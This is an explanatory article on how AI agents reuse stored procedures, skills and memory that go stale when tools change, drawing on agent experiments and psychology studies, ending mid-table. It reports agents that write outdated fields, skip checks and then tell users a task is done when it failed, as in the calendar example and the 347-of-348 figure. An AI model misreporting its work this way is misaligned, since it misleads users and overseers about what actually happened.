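# Outdated procedures in AI agents: why saved shortcuts fail after the environment changes, and how to test and repair them

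## Stored procedures and the conditions they depend on

An AI agent that has completed a task can save the method and reuse it. The method worked under particular conditions, such as a field having a certain name or a certain rule being in force, and usually nobody wrote these conditions down. When one of them changes, the agent may repeat the old method, fail, and report success.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a comparison of agents with and without earlier experience of a task. An agent schedules an event in a calendar service and lists the participants in a field named `attendees`, as the service requires. The service then renames the field to `guests`. Next, the user asks for a "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The tool description supplied with this request lists `guests`, but the agent still writes `attendees`. The service ignores the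 unrecognised field, returns a message that it has accepted the call, and stores an event with no participants. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event. Given the same request without the earlier task, the same model fills in `guests`, and the event includes both people.

### Terms

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model calls tools, reads the results and decides the next step. The harness is the software around the model, which supplies its prompts, tools, memory and loop. The harness can determine where an agent's memory is stored. Microsoft's guide to its code editor, *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, describes one harness that keeps notes in the cloud and an older one that writes them to local files. The environment is everything the agent acts on: tools, files, websites, rules and other programs. For each tool, the agent works from a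 tool definition, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, fields and allowed values.

A stored procedure is a method that worked once and that the agent keeps for reuse. A skill is a stored procedure saved as a named file or script, which the agent can load when a task calls for it. An assumption is a condition of the environment that a procedure needs to succeed, whether or not anyone stated it. One assumption of the calendar agent's procedure was that the service reads participants from `attendees`. A procedure is outdated if it was correct when the agent stored it but is wrong now because the environment has changed.

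In theory, a skill has a place to record its assumptions. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on skills, defines a skill as four components, S = (C, π, T, R). The policy π is the method, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which an agent calls the skill. The applicability condition C is a function that takes the agent's current observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it does not. A complete C for the calendar skill would return 0 once the field was renamed.

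Real skills rarely include such a C. In the widely used Agent Skills format, the agent chooses a skill by comparing the task with the skill's short description. This comparison does not reveal the rename, because a request to schedule a meeting reads the same before and after it. The Agent Skills specification has a `compatibility` field for requirements such as a particular Python version, but the field is optional, holds at most 500 characters, and carries a note that most skills do not need it. In *Agent Skills*, the software developer Simon Willison called the specification "quite heavily under-specified". A stricter format would help only partly, since authors can write down only the assumptions they have noticed, and a field name that has always worked is easy to overlook.

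### Where an agent keeps a procedure

The simplest place to store a procedure is the conversation. The earlier call, with its field names and the service's reply, stays in the text that the model reads when the next request arrives. Nobody has to write or retrieve anything, but the model processes the whole history again at each step, and the procedure is normally lost when the session ends. Revision is awkward because the old call stays in the context even after a user adds a correction, unless the harness removes it. Wang and Sun (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, found that older information in a model's context interferes with updated values.

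The agent can carry the method into later sessions by writing it down in a memory file or note. The harness then either places the whole file in the next session's prompt or retrieves the entries that best match the new request. A few lines of text save the agent from repeating the search. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, a survey of ways to cut the cost of running agents, list as an advantage of text memory that people can inspect and edit it. However, it is difficult to know which line needs editing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on records from earlier sessions, observe that the usual ways of condensing experience into notes lose track of where a fact came from. If a note reads "participants go in `attendees`" but gives no date or service version, an agent that reads it in a later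 session has no reason to doubt it.

In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing an instruction file and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The agent first sees only the skill's name and description and opens the rest when needed. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, the description takes about 50 tokens (word fragments) and the full instruction file about 500, so one agent can have hundreds of skills available. Programmers can test skills written as code like any other program, but Jiang and colleagues note that these skills break when the interfaces they rely on change. They also note that on websites, an instruction such as "fill in the departure field" survives a redesign better than one that names a specific page element. Every agent that loads a skill gets any corrections made to its file, along with any mistakes in it.

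Finally, a procedure can be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers fine-tune a model on records of successful runs, and it learns to follow the method without retrieving a written note. Jiang and colleagues describe such skills as opaque and hard to inspect or audit. Developers can't correct the procedure by editing text, so they have to train the model further, and only tests of its behaviour can show whether it has stopped using the old procedure.

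### What reuse saves, and what the agent no longer sees

Yang and colleagues approximate the cost of an agent's work on a task as

$$\text{Cost} \approx \alpha N_{\text{tok}} + I_{\text{tool}}\,\text{Cost}_{\text{tool}} + I_{\text{mem}}\,\text{Cost}_{\text{mem}} + I_{\text{retry}}\,\text{Cost}_{\text{retry}}$$

where N_tok is the number of tokens the model generates, α is the cost of each, and every I equals 1 if the agent uses tools, consults memory or retries, and 0 if it does not. A stored procedure adds to the memory term and reduces the others, because the agent plans less, makes fewer tool calls and needs less trial and error. A skill that took effort to create pays for itself over many uses. Memory can also improve the work itself. When GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, tested stored memories in its Copilot coding agent, developers merged 90% of the agent's proposed changes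 with memories and 83% without.

Some of the tool calls that a saved procedure lets an agent skip are lookups, in which it reads the current documentation before acting. An agent might first use a lookup to find the name of a field. If the field is later renamed, another lookup would give the new name. The same step therefore often both finds a method and detects a change, so an agent that skips it loses that chance to detect the change. Xu and colleagues found that agents with earlier experience of a task searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs, whether or not that experience was still valid.

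In the calendar case, the agent repeated the old field name even though the tool definition in its context already contained the new one. It failed to use information it already had, which is a different fault from failing to look it up and may need a different remedy.

The cost formula also doesn't penalize an outdated call that fails without an error. The agent sees no reason to retry, so the retry term stays at zero, and the formula rates the run that left Grace and Erin off the event as efficient.

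### Announced, error-producing and silent changes

An agent may learn of a change to its environment from a notice, from an error, or not at all. A notice could be an update message in the prompt or a new version number in the tool definition. It is useful only if the agent connects it with the step it is about to take.

An error-producing change comes without a warning, but the old method visibly fails. If the calendar service rejected fields it did not recognise, the agent's call would return an error message, and the agent would have a reason to read the definition again. Xu and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues (2026) found agents' recovery was 37% lower after implicit failures than after explicit errors.

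A silent change produces no warning or error when the agent uses the old method. Whether a change is silent depends on the service as much as on the change. Renaming a field, for example, is silent if the service ignores unknown fields but produces an error if the service rejects them. Tolerant services seem to be common. SilentProbe, a 2026 study of production APIs (interfaces that programs use to call a service) cited by Xu and colleagues, examined calls that break documented constraints. These calls failed silently for 44 of the 61 constraints that appeared only in the documentation's prose, and for none of the 111 in machine-checkable form. In a separate check, four of five endpoints ignored a parameter that the interface did not declare, although five is a very small sample.

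Strict checking can't catch changes that leave the form of a request untouched. In the task manager Todoist, priority is a whole number from 1 to 4. Xu and colleagues compared Todoist's own API reference with two connectors that give agents access to the service, and found that 1 is the highest priority in some places and 4 in others. If an agent reuses the numbering from one interface on another that reverses it, the request has the opposite meaning but is still valid, so the service will accept it. A tool definition that specifies only "integer from 1 to 4" is identical in both cases. Unless the documentation states which number is highest, the agent can discover the error only by a read-back, which means inspecting the stored result after acting and comparing it with the request.

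### Failures that look similar

An agent can also fail because the rule it stored was never right. Ding and colleagues distinguish a lesson drawn from a single failed run, which can become a lasting rule without being tested, from a skill that did succeed but can become wrong after the goal or the environment changes. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks, on which carefully curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to incorrect or overly specific rules of thumb. Such rules can hurt performance even when the environment has not changed, so a harmful skill is not necessarily outdated.

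The word "shortcut" is a second source of confusion. A stored procedure is a shortcut in the everyday sense because it saves work. Some machine-learning researchers use the word for a spurious feature, one that accompanied the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. It then fails on a cow on a beach, and it would have failed on the day its training ended. The field `attendees`, in contrast, was correct until the service renamed it. More varied training pictures can fix the classifier, but a training set can't contain a field name that a service introduced after the training data was collected. The two problems can overlap when a habit is stored in the model's weights. A model trained on a single website may learn to click at a certain position instead of looking for the button's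 label. If a redesign moves the button, the click fails because the habit is outdated and because it relied on a spurious feature.

The calendar failure is nearly the reverse of forgetting. An agent forgets a procedure when someone deletes the note, the harness cuts the conversation short, or later training overwrites a habit. The calendar agent still remembered the whole procedure. It reproduced the old field name exactly and put the right people in it.

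If the old version of a service is still available, rerunning the task on it helps to tell these failures apart. An outdated procedure still works there, but a forgotten one fails, and one that was never right usually fails too. A procedure that relies on a spurious feature fails on unfamiliar cases even in the old version. Often the operator has shut down the old version, so only records of earlier runs can show whether the procedure ever worked.

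### Skills and memory in deployed agents

Both forms of storage spread quickly in late 2025 and 2026. Anthropic developed the Agent Skills format and published it as an open standard on December 18, 2025, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. By June 2026 the Agent Skills website listed 37 products that support the format, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Microsoft documents the same format for its own agent framework. Jiang and colleagues report that ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the agent framework OpenClaw, grew to more than 10,700 entries within weeks of its launch.

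Persistent memory has gone from optional to on by default in at least one large product. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) opened Copilot's memory to all paid plans as a public preview. In March, it turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Both changes concern availability, so they don't show how often agents rely on stored procedures in daily work.

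Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and concluded that almost no system revalidates a stored procedure when reusing it. The few exceptions they name include MemP, which explicitly retires stale procedures, and a method that tests whether a skill still produces its intended outcome as the environment changes. Only 27 of the works offer any way to roll back the effects of a bad record. They present their collection as an overview of the field, not a complete count, and it represents published research better than commercial products.

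Copilot's memory is a commercial exception, although it mostly stores facts about a codebase, such as conventions and build commands, rather than whole procedures. It stores each fact with a reference to the lines of code that support it. The agent is instructed to read those lines before using the fact, and to store a corrected version if they contradict it. GitHub planted false memories as a test and reports that the agents caught the contradictions in every case, but does not say how many cases it tested. GitHub also deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

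The check covers only the repository. Suppose a memory records that the company's calendar service expects a field named `attendees` and cites the line of code that sends it. If an outside provider renames the field, the cited line stays the same, so the memory passes the check even though it is outdated.

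## Comparing agents with current, outdated and no experience

A memory can pass a check like Copilot's and still be outdated, so an operator needs to know how much damage outdated experience does. The operator can measure this by giving three agents the same final task in the same environment. The first agent has already done a similar task in that environment, so its experience is valid. The second did the similar task before the environment changed, so its experience is outdated. The third has done no earlier task. Experimenters call each condition an arm.

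### Why the test needs all three arms

Let S_valid, S_out and S_none be the success rates of agents with valid, outdated and no experience. Two differences matter:

$$\text{cost} = S_{\text{valid}} - S_{\text{out}} \qquad\qquad \text{harm} = S_{\text{none}} - S_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose agents succeed in 90% of tasks with current experience and in 60% with outdated experience. To decide how to respond to this drop of 30 percentage points, the operator also needs the success rate of agents with no experience. If that rate is also 60%, the outdated experience has merely stopped helping. If it is 80%, the outdated experience is making agents perform worse, and the operator would do better to delete the memory. The no-experience test is also the easiest to run, since it needs only a fresh session with the memory switched off.

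An agent with experience reads a longer prompt than an agent without it, and the extra text might distract the model even if every word is still true. The valid arm rules out this explanation. The test in *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) lacks this arm. Its agents crossed a grid of 64 squares, some ice and some deadly holes, with a memory that described every square. The experimenters then swapped ice and holes on some squares, but the agents could see the whole current grid. In one condition, the swaps made about 14% of the memory entries wrong. GPT-4o died in 74% of runs with this outdated memory and 28% with no memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 died in 50% and 30%. Reading 64 unnecessary lines could have caused some of this damage. However, GPT-4o's death rate fell to 32% when a filter removed the entries it flagged as outdated, so the false entries probably caused most of the harm.

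*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Turowski, 2026) kept the amount of text constant instead. Each model answered a question from four statements. When an obsolete version of the answer replaced one unrelated statement, accuracy fell from 100% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 88% for Qwen3-14B. The models only answered questions without tools, but the result shows that an outdated statement can reduce accuracy even when it doesn't make the prompt longer.

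The final task must also be possible without experience. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) built a benchmark in which an agent needs a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund. Agents without memory scored 0.00 on these tasks, so any success came from the memory. However, the tasks cannot show whether memory does harm, because no agent can score below zero.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a condition for when a memory that keeps every entry becomes worse than none. Let ξ be the probability that retrieval places an outdated value in the prompt, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from entries that are still correct. The memory does net harm when

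$$\xi\eta > b$$

If an outdated note appears in half of the tasks and the agent follows it in 80% of those, the other entries have to raise the success rate by more than 40 percentage points to make up for it. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues where the correct tool choice reversed, success was 31% without memory and 21% with a memory that kept every entry. The simulation used fixed programs instead of language models, so it illustrates how outdated entries can outweigh useful ones but doesn't measure how often this happens with real agents.

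### Three small services in two versions each

Xu and colleagues ran all three arms on language-model agents. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. In some pairs, a field or value changes. For example, the calendar takes either an end time or a duration in minutes, and the highest priority is either `urgent` or `p0`. In other pairs, a number keeps its range but changes its meaning. Priority 1 can be the highest or the lowest, day 0 can be Monday or Sunday, January can be month 1 or month 0, and a duration can be in minutes or seconds.

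All of these changes are silent. The service ignores fields or values it doesn't know and interprets numbers according to its current version. The agent can still find out what happened, because separate tools return the stored record in plain words such as "Highest" or "Tuesday". It can also search the service's current documentation at any time.

Complete documentation gives the fields, the values and their meanings, while incomplete documentation gives only a range, such as "an integer from 1 to 4". In the incomplete condition, the user explains the number in the earlier request but not in the final one. For example, the user might say earlier that priority 4 is the highest on this service.

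The agent gains its experience by doing the earlier task itself. Xu and colleagues discarded failed attempts and allowed up to ten, so every experienced agent had completed the earlier task successfully. They then gave the agent the final task as the next message in the same conversation. They ran each change in both directions, so the average loss in success rate from outdated experience also equals the average adaptation gap, which is the success rate in the original environment minus the success rate in the changed one, on the same tasks.

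The study covered 12,624 episodes, each consisting of a final task and any earlier tasks. Each agent ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3 or Muse-Glimmer-30B. The analysis excludes 136 episodes, mostly because the agent never succeeded at the earlier task. Nearly all of those involved the weekday change.

The authors preregistered most of the conditions with complete documentation, fixing the design, predictions and analysis before collecting the data. Every directional prediction held. They did not preregister the conditions with incomplete documentation. The preregistered comparisons measure cost, and none directly compares outdated experience with no experience. The harm figures below are therefore exploratory, although the differences are many times larger than their standard errors.

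### Outdated experience did worse than none

| What changed, and where the agent could find it | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number, not in the documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Field or value, only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value, also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Meaning of a number, only in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |

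With incomplete documentation, valid experience helped by 37 points and outdated experience hurt by 40. Agents without experience had to guess. Every change ran in both directions, so their guess was right about half the time, and some of them corrected a wrong guess afterwards. Agents with outdated experience got the first write wrong in every run. Most of the harm therefore comes from agents following a rule that is certain to be wrong instead of guessing.

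How much harm an outdated rule does depends on how often agents would guess correctly without it. Agents without experience succeeded in every run when January was month 1, in 40% of runs when it was month 0, and in 17% when the calendar expected durations in seconds. An outdated rule can do little further harm when agents without one would nearly always fail.

The user had told these agents what the numbers meant on this service, and nothing in the later request or the documentation contradicted it. A human assistant might well have acted as the agents did, so calling them careless on this evidence alone would be unfair.

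Complete documentation is a stricter test of the agent, because the right answer is available before it acts. Agents without experience found that answer nearly every time, but agents with outdated experience mostly did not. They succeeded in only 49% of runs, even with the new field listed in the tool definition. In the paper's appendix, Xu and colleagues write that complete documentation hides both the value of experience and the harm of outdated experience. Their results support only the first claim. Valid experience could add little because agents without experience already succeeded in 88–100% of runs, but outdated experience lowered the success rate by 46 to 74 percentage points.

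These figures give a rough estimate of when keeping the experience is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that it is outdated. With incomplete documentation, the expected gain of 37(1 − p) points exceeds the expected loss of 40p points if p is below about 0.48. When complete documentation explains the meaning of a number, the gain is 12 points and the loss 46, so the limit drops to about 0.21. For a changed field or value, the experience does not improve success and can only save time and model calls. The estimate treats all failures as equally bad, which favors the experienced agent because its failures are hard to notice. In failed runs with outdated experience, the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of 348 cases with complete documentation and in 92% of cases with incomplete documentation.

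### From the earlier call to the false report

In most failures with outdated experience, the agent wrote the request in the old form without searching the documentation, then reported success without reading back the result.

The drop in lookups is clearest when the documentation is the only source. Agents without experience searched it before their first write in every run if a field or value had changed, and in 70% of runs if the meaning of a number had changed. For agents with outdated experience, the rates were 1% and 0%. But when the tool definition listed the current fields, agents without experience searched in only 25% of runs and still succeeded every time, because they could read the field in the definition. So skipped lookups can't explain why experienced agents, like the one that left Grace and Erin off the event, failed in half of the runs with such a definition.

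The agents seem to have copied their earlier calls rather than remembered documentation. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks that involved a renamed field or a changed structure, the agent had made no lookup, so the conversation contained no documentation of the old version. The first write of the final task still repeated the old field in 61% of these runs. Agents even copied details that the task left open. When only the documentation described the interface, experienced agents wrote the start time in the same format as before in every run, while agents without experience used that format in 77%.

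After a wrong first write, the outcome depended almost entirely on whether the agent read the result back. In the runs with complete documentation and typed tool definitions, 184 agents wrote the old form without inspecting the result, and 183 of them failed. Another 97 wrote the old form but inspected the result, and 94 of them corrected the error.

Xu and colleagues summarise this pattern by saying that experienced agents stop checking. This is accurate for lookups, but their data suggest that experience barely changed how often agents read back the stored record. With incomplete documentation, they did so in 33% of runs without experience, 32% with valid experience and 30% with outdated experience. Most agents weren't in the habit of reading back even without experience, and experience removed the lookup that would have made up for this.

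Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With complete documentation and typed definitions, success with outdated experience ranged from 5% for MiniMax-M3 to 100% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Qwen was no better at noticing the change beforehand and wrote the old form first in 88% of runs, but it read back every result and then repaired the errors. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never read back their results in this condition. Operators can learn a lot about how an agent will cope with silent changes from how often it checks its own writes.

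The text that agents produce before acting is a poorer guide. Agents without experience mentioned a plan to check the documentation in 69% of the runs that contained such text, compared with 6% for agents with valid experience and 9% for those with outdated experience. Agents referred to the earlier task in about a quarter of runs, whether their experience was valid or outdated. These counts are approximate because they come from keyword searches, but they show no difference that would alert someone reading the text that the experience was out of date.

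### Where the agent keeps its experience, and how much it has

In the experiments described so far, the earlier task stayed in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also compared this with three other ways of storing the experience: a memory file the agent wrote, the three best-matching entries retrieved from that file, and a skill consisting of a script and a note. To make the agents use what they had stored, they wrote final requests that depended on the earlier task. For example, the user might introduce two people as "my review panel" and later ask for a meeting with the panel.

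| Storage | Success, valid | Success, outdated | Cost in points | Searched documentation first (outdated) | Old form in first write (outdated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 53 | 2% | 83% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 27 | 24% | 37% |
| Retrieved entries | 96% | 76% | 20 | 34% | 27% |
| Skill | 91% | 61% | 30 | 27% | 71% |

Agents succeeded considerably less often after a change, whichever form of storage they used. They remembered the right content, such as the members of the panel, in at least 95% of first writes, but made mistakes with the interface. Without experience they succeeded in only 3–10% of these tasks, so this comparison has the same limitation as the benchmark by Mishra and Mishra: it measures how much success agents lose when their experience becomes outdated, but can't show whether outdated experience is worse than none.

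It is not clear why notes did better than the conversation. Agents must often have departed from a note that contained the old field or value, because between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded it and the agents' first write used it in only 37% of runs. Notes that left out the exact call therefore can't fully explain the result. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) finds that agents often fail to use condensed experience, partly because many notes are vague and partly because models favour the text immediately around the task over retrieved text. This is a possible reason, since an agent that gives less weight to its notes would be affected less when they become outdated. But the agents given notes in this comparison had no trouble using them to find the right participants. They also searched the documentation far more often than agents with the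 conversation in view, which may be the simpler explanation. Xu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Choosing scripts for their reliability carries a risk when the environment changes. With skills, the first write used the old form in 71% of runs, almost twice the rate for memory files. A script hard-codes the field name, and the agent can run it without composing the request again.

With outdated experience, agents' success rate fell as they had more practice, from 46% with one earlier task of the same kind in the conversation to 33% with three and 26% with ten. With valid experience, it stayed at 97% or above, so the longer conversation alone did not confuse the agents. Lookups fell from 4% of runs to none. The authors had predicted the drop between one and three tasks but made no prediction about the smaller drop between three and ten. A long record of success on one version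 of a service is therefore a poor reason to trust an agent on the next version.

### Histories that researchers write themselves

Many studies of agent memory save effort by giving the agent an invented history. Xu and colleagues tested whether this changes the result. They wrote a history of an earlier task in which the agent makes the correct call for the old version, reads back the record and confirms it. After the environment changed, agents given this history succeeded in 88% of final tasks, compared with 46% for agents that had done the earlier task themselves.

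The researcher-written history made the agents look safer because they copied its checking step as well as its field names. After their first write, 84% of them read back the result, compared with 30% of agents with their own history. A researcher who writes a tidy example naturally includes this check, and so teaches the agent the step that would catch its mistake. The measured loss was 11 points with the researcher-written history and 54 with the agents' own.

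Removing the read-back from the invented history lowered success to 58%. That is still 12 points higher than with the agents' own experience, even though agents given the edited history read back less often, in only 17% of runs. Something else about an invented history must make agents less likely to fail, but the paper doesn't identify it.

A test of an experienced agent should therefore use records from that agent's own work. If a vendor reports that its agent handles changed tools well, the first questions are who wrote the history in the agent's memory and whether that history contained a check.

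### Experience-following when nothing has changed

Agents also copy their earlier work when the environment is stable. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the term experience-following for an agent's tendency to produce output very similar to a stored output when the new task closely resembles the stored one. They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one planned short driving paths (2,000 tasks), and one identified types of network attack (1,200 tasks). For each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar records from memory as examples. The researchers then measured how similar the new task was to the retrieved tasks, and how similar its output was to theirs. Both measures rose together as the memory grew, and checks with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed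 the same pattern.

Xiong and colleagues also varied which results entered the memory. The driving agent succeeded 41% of the time with a fixed set of correct examples. Storing every new result lowered its success rate to 32%, while storing only results that matched the known correct answer closely enough raised it to 51%. The hospital agent's rates, in the same order, were 17%, 13% and 39%. The network agent's rates stayed between 60% and 63%. The researchers describe a cycle in which an agent copies an error from memory, stores its own faulty result, and later copies that result too.

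*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) extends this to rules and summaries. An agent that infers a false rule from its experience acts on that rule, then infers it again from the results. Deleting the original note may not remove the error, because later notes can contain it too.

However, a correlation between similar tasks and similar outputs does not prove copying. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would show some of the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues found better evidence when they added random errors to the driving agent's stored examples and its performance dropped quickly. The experiment by Xu and colleagues distinguishes more clearly between copying and similar correct answers. After the rename from `attendees` to `guests`, the new task resembles the old one but requires a different call, so an agent that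 writes `attendees` must be using either the earlier task or a default of its own. Agents without experience almost never made this mistake when the definition listed `guests`, which leaves the earlier task as the source.

The two studies also have different baselines. The fixed memory in the study by Xiong and colleagues contained 100 or more records, so their comparison shows that agents do worse when bad records are added than when they keep a small stock of mostly good examples. It doesn't show whether the agents would have done better with no memory.

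### How far the result carries

The services in "Experience Rot" are small and synthetic, and each pair of versions differs in one detail. This probably overstates the problem, because real updates often change several things at once, and one of those changes may produce an error that prompts the agent to look again. The experiment may also understate the problem, because the complete documentation was always correct and available in a single call, while real documentation can be out of date. The standard errors cover only variation between task instances, so they don't indicate how much the results would differ with other services or models.

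The choice of models is a larger limitation. None of the six is a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and three are labelled "Flash", a name developers usually give to smaller and cheaper versions. The paper dates from November 2026, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication on leading models yet, though several related experiments include them.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes which identifiers call which tools and counts how often an agent makes a call that no longer works. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 such calls per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Persistent memory reduced the count for most models but raised it slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2.38 to 2.76. The count is an imperfect measure because an agent that gives up early also makes fewer outdated calls.

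*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) tests agents while changing which group of tools works reliably. When a new group became reliable, Claude Opus 4.8 started using it but kept using others too, and only about a third of its tool use went to the reliable group. When the original group became reliable again, the share was 97%. GPT-5.5 also spread its tool use over several groups after a change to a new one. The Opus results come from six runs per change.

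Claude Opus 5 made a similar error in a computer game whose horizontal control reverses between levels. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in all three runs, the model kept using the old direction in the next level, then corrected it in its scripts. In one run, it kept using the corrected direction in the following level, where that direction was wrong too.

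Stronger models thus also start with the old method at least some of the time. These experiments don't show whether such models would recover from a silent change. In the game, the markers visibly move the wrong way. A calendar that accepts the request but drops the guests gives no such sign, so recovery would depend on whether the agent checks its result unprompted. Qwen3.8-Flash did so every time, which suggests that the habit isn't limited to the largest models. The harness may matter as much. Xu and colleagues used a minimal loop and expect that a harness with its own verification step could give different results.

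The authors do not claim to know why experience reduces lookups. Experience-following fits the data, since agents copied more closely when they had more earlier tasks to draw on. The position of the text also fits, since the same documentation was far more effective when attached to the request than when placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the agent's context. The authors also point to people who keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available, but they claim only that the behaviour looks similar. A more ordinary explanation is that an agent without experience searches only because it needs a field name, which an experienced agent already has from the earlier call. If so, experience has not made the agent less careful, and an agent that looks careful on its first task may only have been missing information.

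## Testing whether an agent knows its environment or only a routine

As long as the calendar service stays the same, an agent that knows how the service reads participants and an agent that only repeats a call that once worked will both write `attendees`. A tester can tell them apart by changing the service and watching what each agent does.

As a working definition, an agent knows a feature of its environment if its behaviour changes correctly when that feature changes, without retraining on the new case. The agent may use new documentation, an error or a stored record to adapt. If its developers first fine-tune it on the new version, success is only weak evidence that it knows the environment, because the training may only have replaced one routine with another. An agent also fails if it alters behaviour that should stay the same. For example, when a service reverses its priority numbers,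 the agent should still enter the task's title and date as before.

The test is fair only if the agent could have found out about the change. If no document, error or record reveals it, even an agent that knew the old version thoroughly will fail.

### Water jars, levers and mazes

Psychologists used tests like this long before there were language models. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C. In one practice problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

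$$B - A - 2C = 127 - 21 - 2 \times 3 = 100$$

The same rule, B − A − 2C, solves several practice problems in a row. The next problem has jars of 23 (A), 49 (B) and 3 (C) units and a target of 20. The practised rule works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but so does the shorter A − C, since 23 − 3 = 20. Most people with practice used the long rule, while people without practice nearly always found the short one. In a third kind of problem, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units, and the target is 25. The practised rule now gives 42, while A − C gives 25. Many people with practice failed to solve this problem, although newcomers found it easy.

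A tester who counted only correct answers would miss the habit in the second problem, because the old rule still works there and only adds extra pouring. The third problem shows the harm, but only when participants are compared with people who had no practice. Participants could see that the old rule gave 42 instead of 25, but they still had trouble finding another rule.

Animal researchers change the value of the result instead. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with the lever absent, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, so those rats came to avoid them. Finally, they returned the lever but had it deliver no food. The rats that avoided the pellets pressed less than the others. Since no pellets arrived during the test, these rats could not have learned then that pressing led to food they now avoided. They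 must have combined two separate lessons, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets cause illness.

Adams (1982) found that rats with much more practice kept pressing anyway, which psychologists took as a sign that a purposeful action had become a habit. This effect of extra practice has been hard to reproduce in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported it, but de Wit and colleagues (2018) failed to find it in five experiments. Similarly, the more Xu and colleagues' agents had practiced, the worse they did after a change, but the human research is too inconsistent to support that finding.

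Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) changed the available routes to food rather than the reward. Their maze had a short, a medium and a long path, and the short and medium paths shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked the short path near its start, rats took the medium one. When they blocked the shared stretch, most rats went straight to the long path. A rat that had learned only a ranking of the paths would have tried the medium path first. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success.

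### Which change makes which kind of knowledge outdated

An agent can pass either the lever test or the maze test and fail the other, depending on what it has stored. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested this in people with a six-state task.

In this example, each state is a room. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which pays 10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which pays 1. After learning this, a participant prefers to start in room 1. The experimenter then changes something and lets the participant experience the change from rooms 3 and 4 only. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that the final choice between rooms 1 and 2 tests how well people can work out the consequences of the change, because they have not revisited either room since it happened.

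In reward revaluation, the rewards swap, so room 5 gives a reward of 1 and room 6 gives 10. In transition revaluation, the rewards stay in place but the doors swap, so room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. After either change, starting in room 1 is worth 1 and starting in room 2 is worth 10.

The simplest agent stores a value for each choice, here 10 for room 1 and 1 for room 2, but it keeps no record of where these values came from. Neither change affects them until the agent starts from room 1 or 2 again and learns new values by trial and error.

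A second kind of agent stores which states it expects to visit. Researchers call this the successor representation. It is a table M in which the entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′ after starting in s, with later visits usually counting for less. The agent keeps the rewards R separately and multiplies the two when it needs a value:

$$V = MR, \qquad V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

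If later visits count in full, the row of M for room 1 contains a 1 for rooms 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 for the rest. At first, V(1) = 1 × 10 = 10. When the payments swap, the agent updates R(5) to 1, and V(1) becomes 1 without any new visit to room 1. *Reward Bases* derives the general result that an agent with M can recompute the value of every state under its current way of choosing as soon as the rewards change. When the doors swap instead, the agent corrects the row for room 3, where it saw the new door, but the row for room 1 still predicts a visit to room 5, so V(1) remains 10.

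M can also mislead the agent when only the rewards change. Its entries reflect the choices the agent made while learning, so they become outdated if new rewards make a different choice best in a later room. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes both weaknesses. The second weakness doesn't arise in the six rooms because the agent only chooses where to start.

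A third kind of agent stores a model of single steps, such as "room 3 leads to room 5", and works through them each time it chooses. After either change, it replaces one step and gets the right answer. As Momennejad and colleagues note, this takes more time and working memory than using stored results, and an agent may have to approximate in large environments.

| What the agent stores | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the payments swap | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the doors swap |
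|---|---|---|
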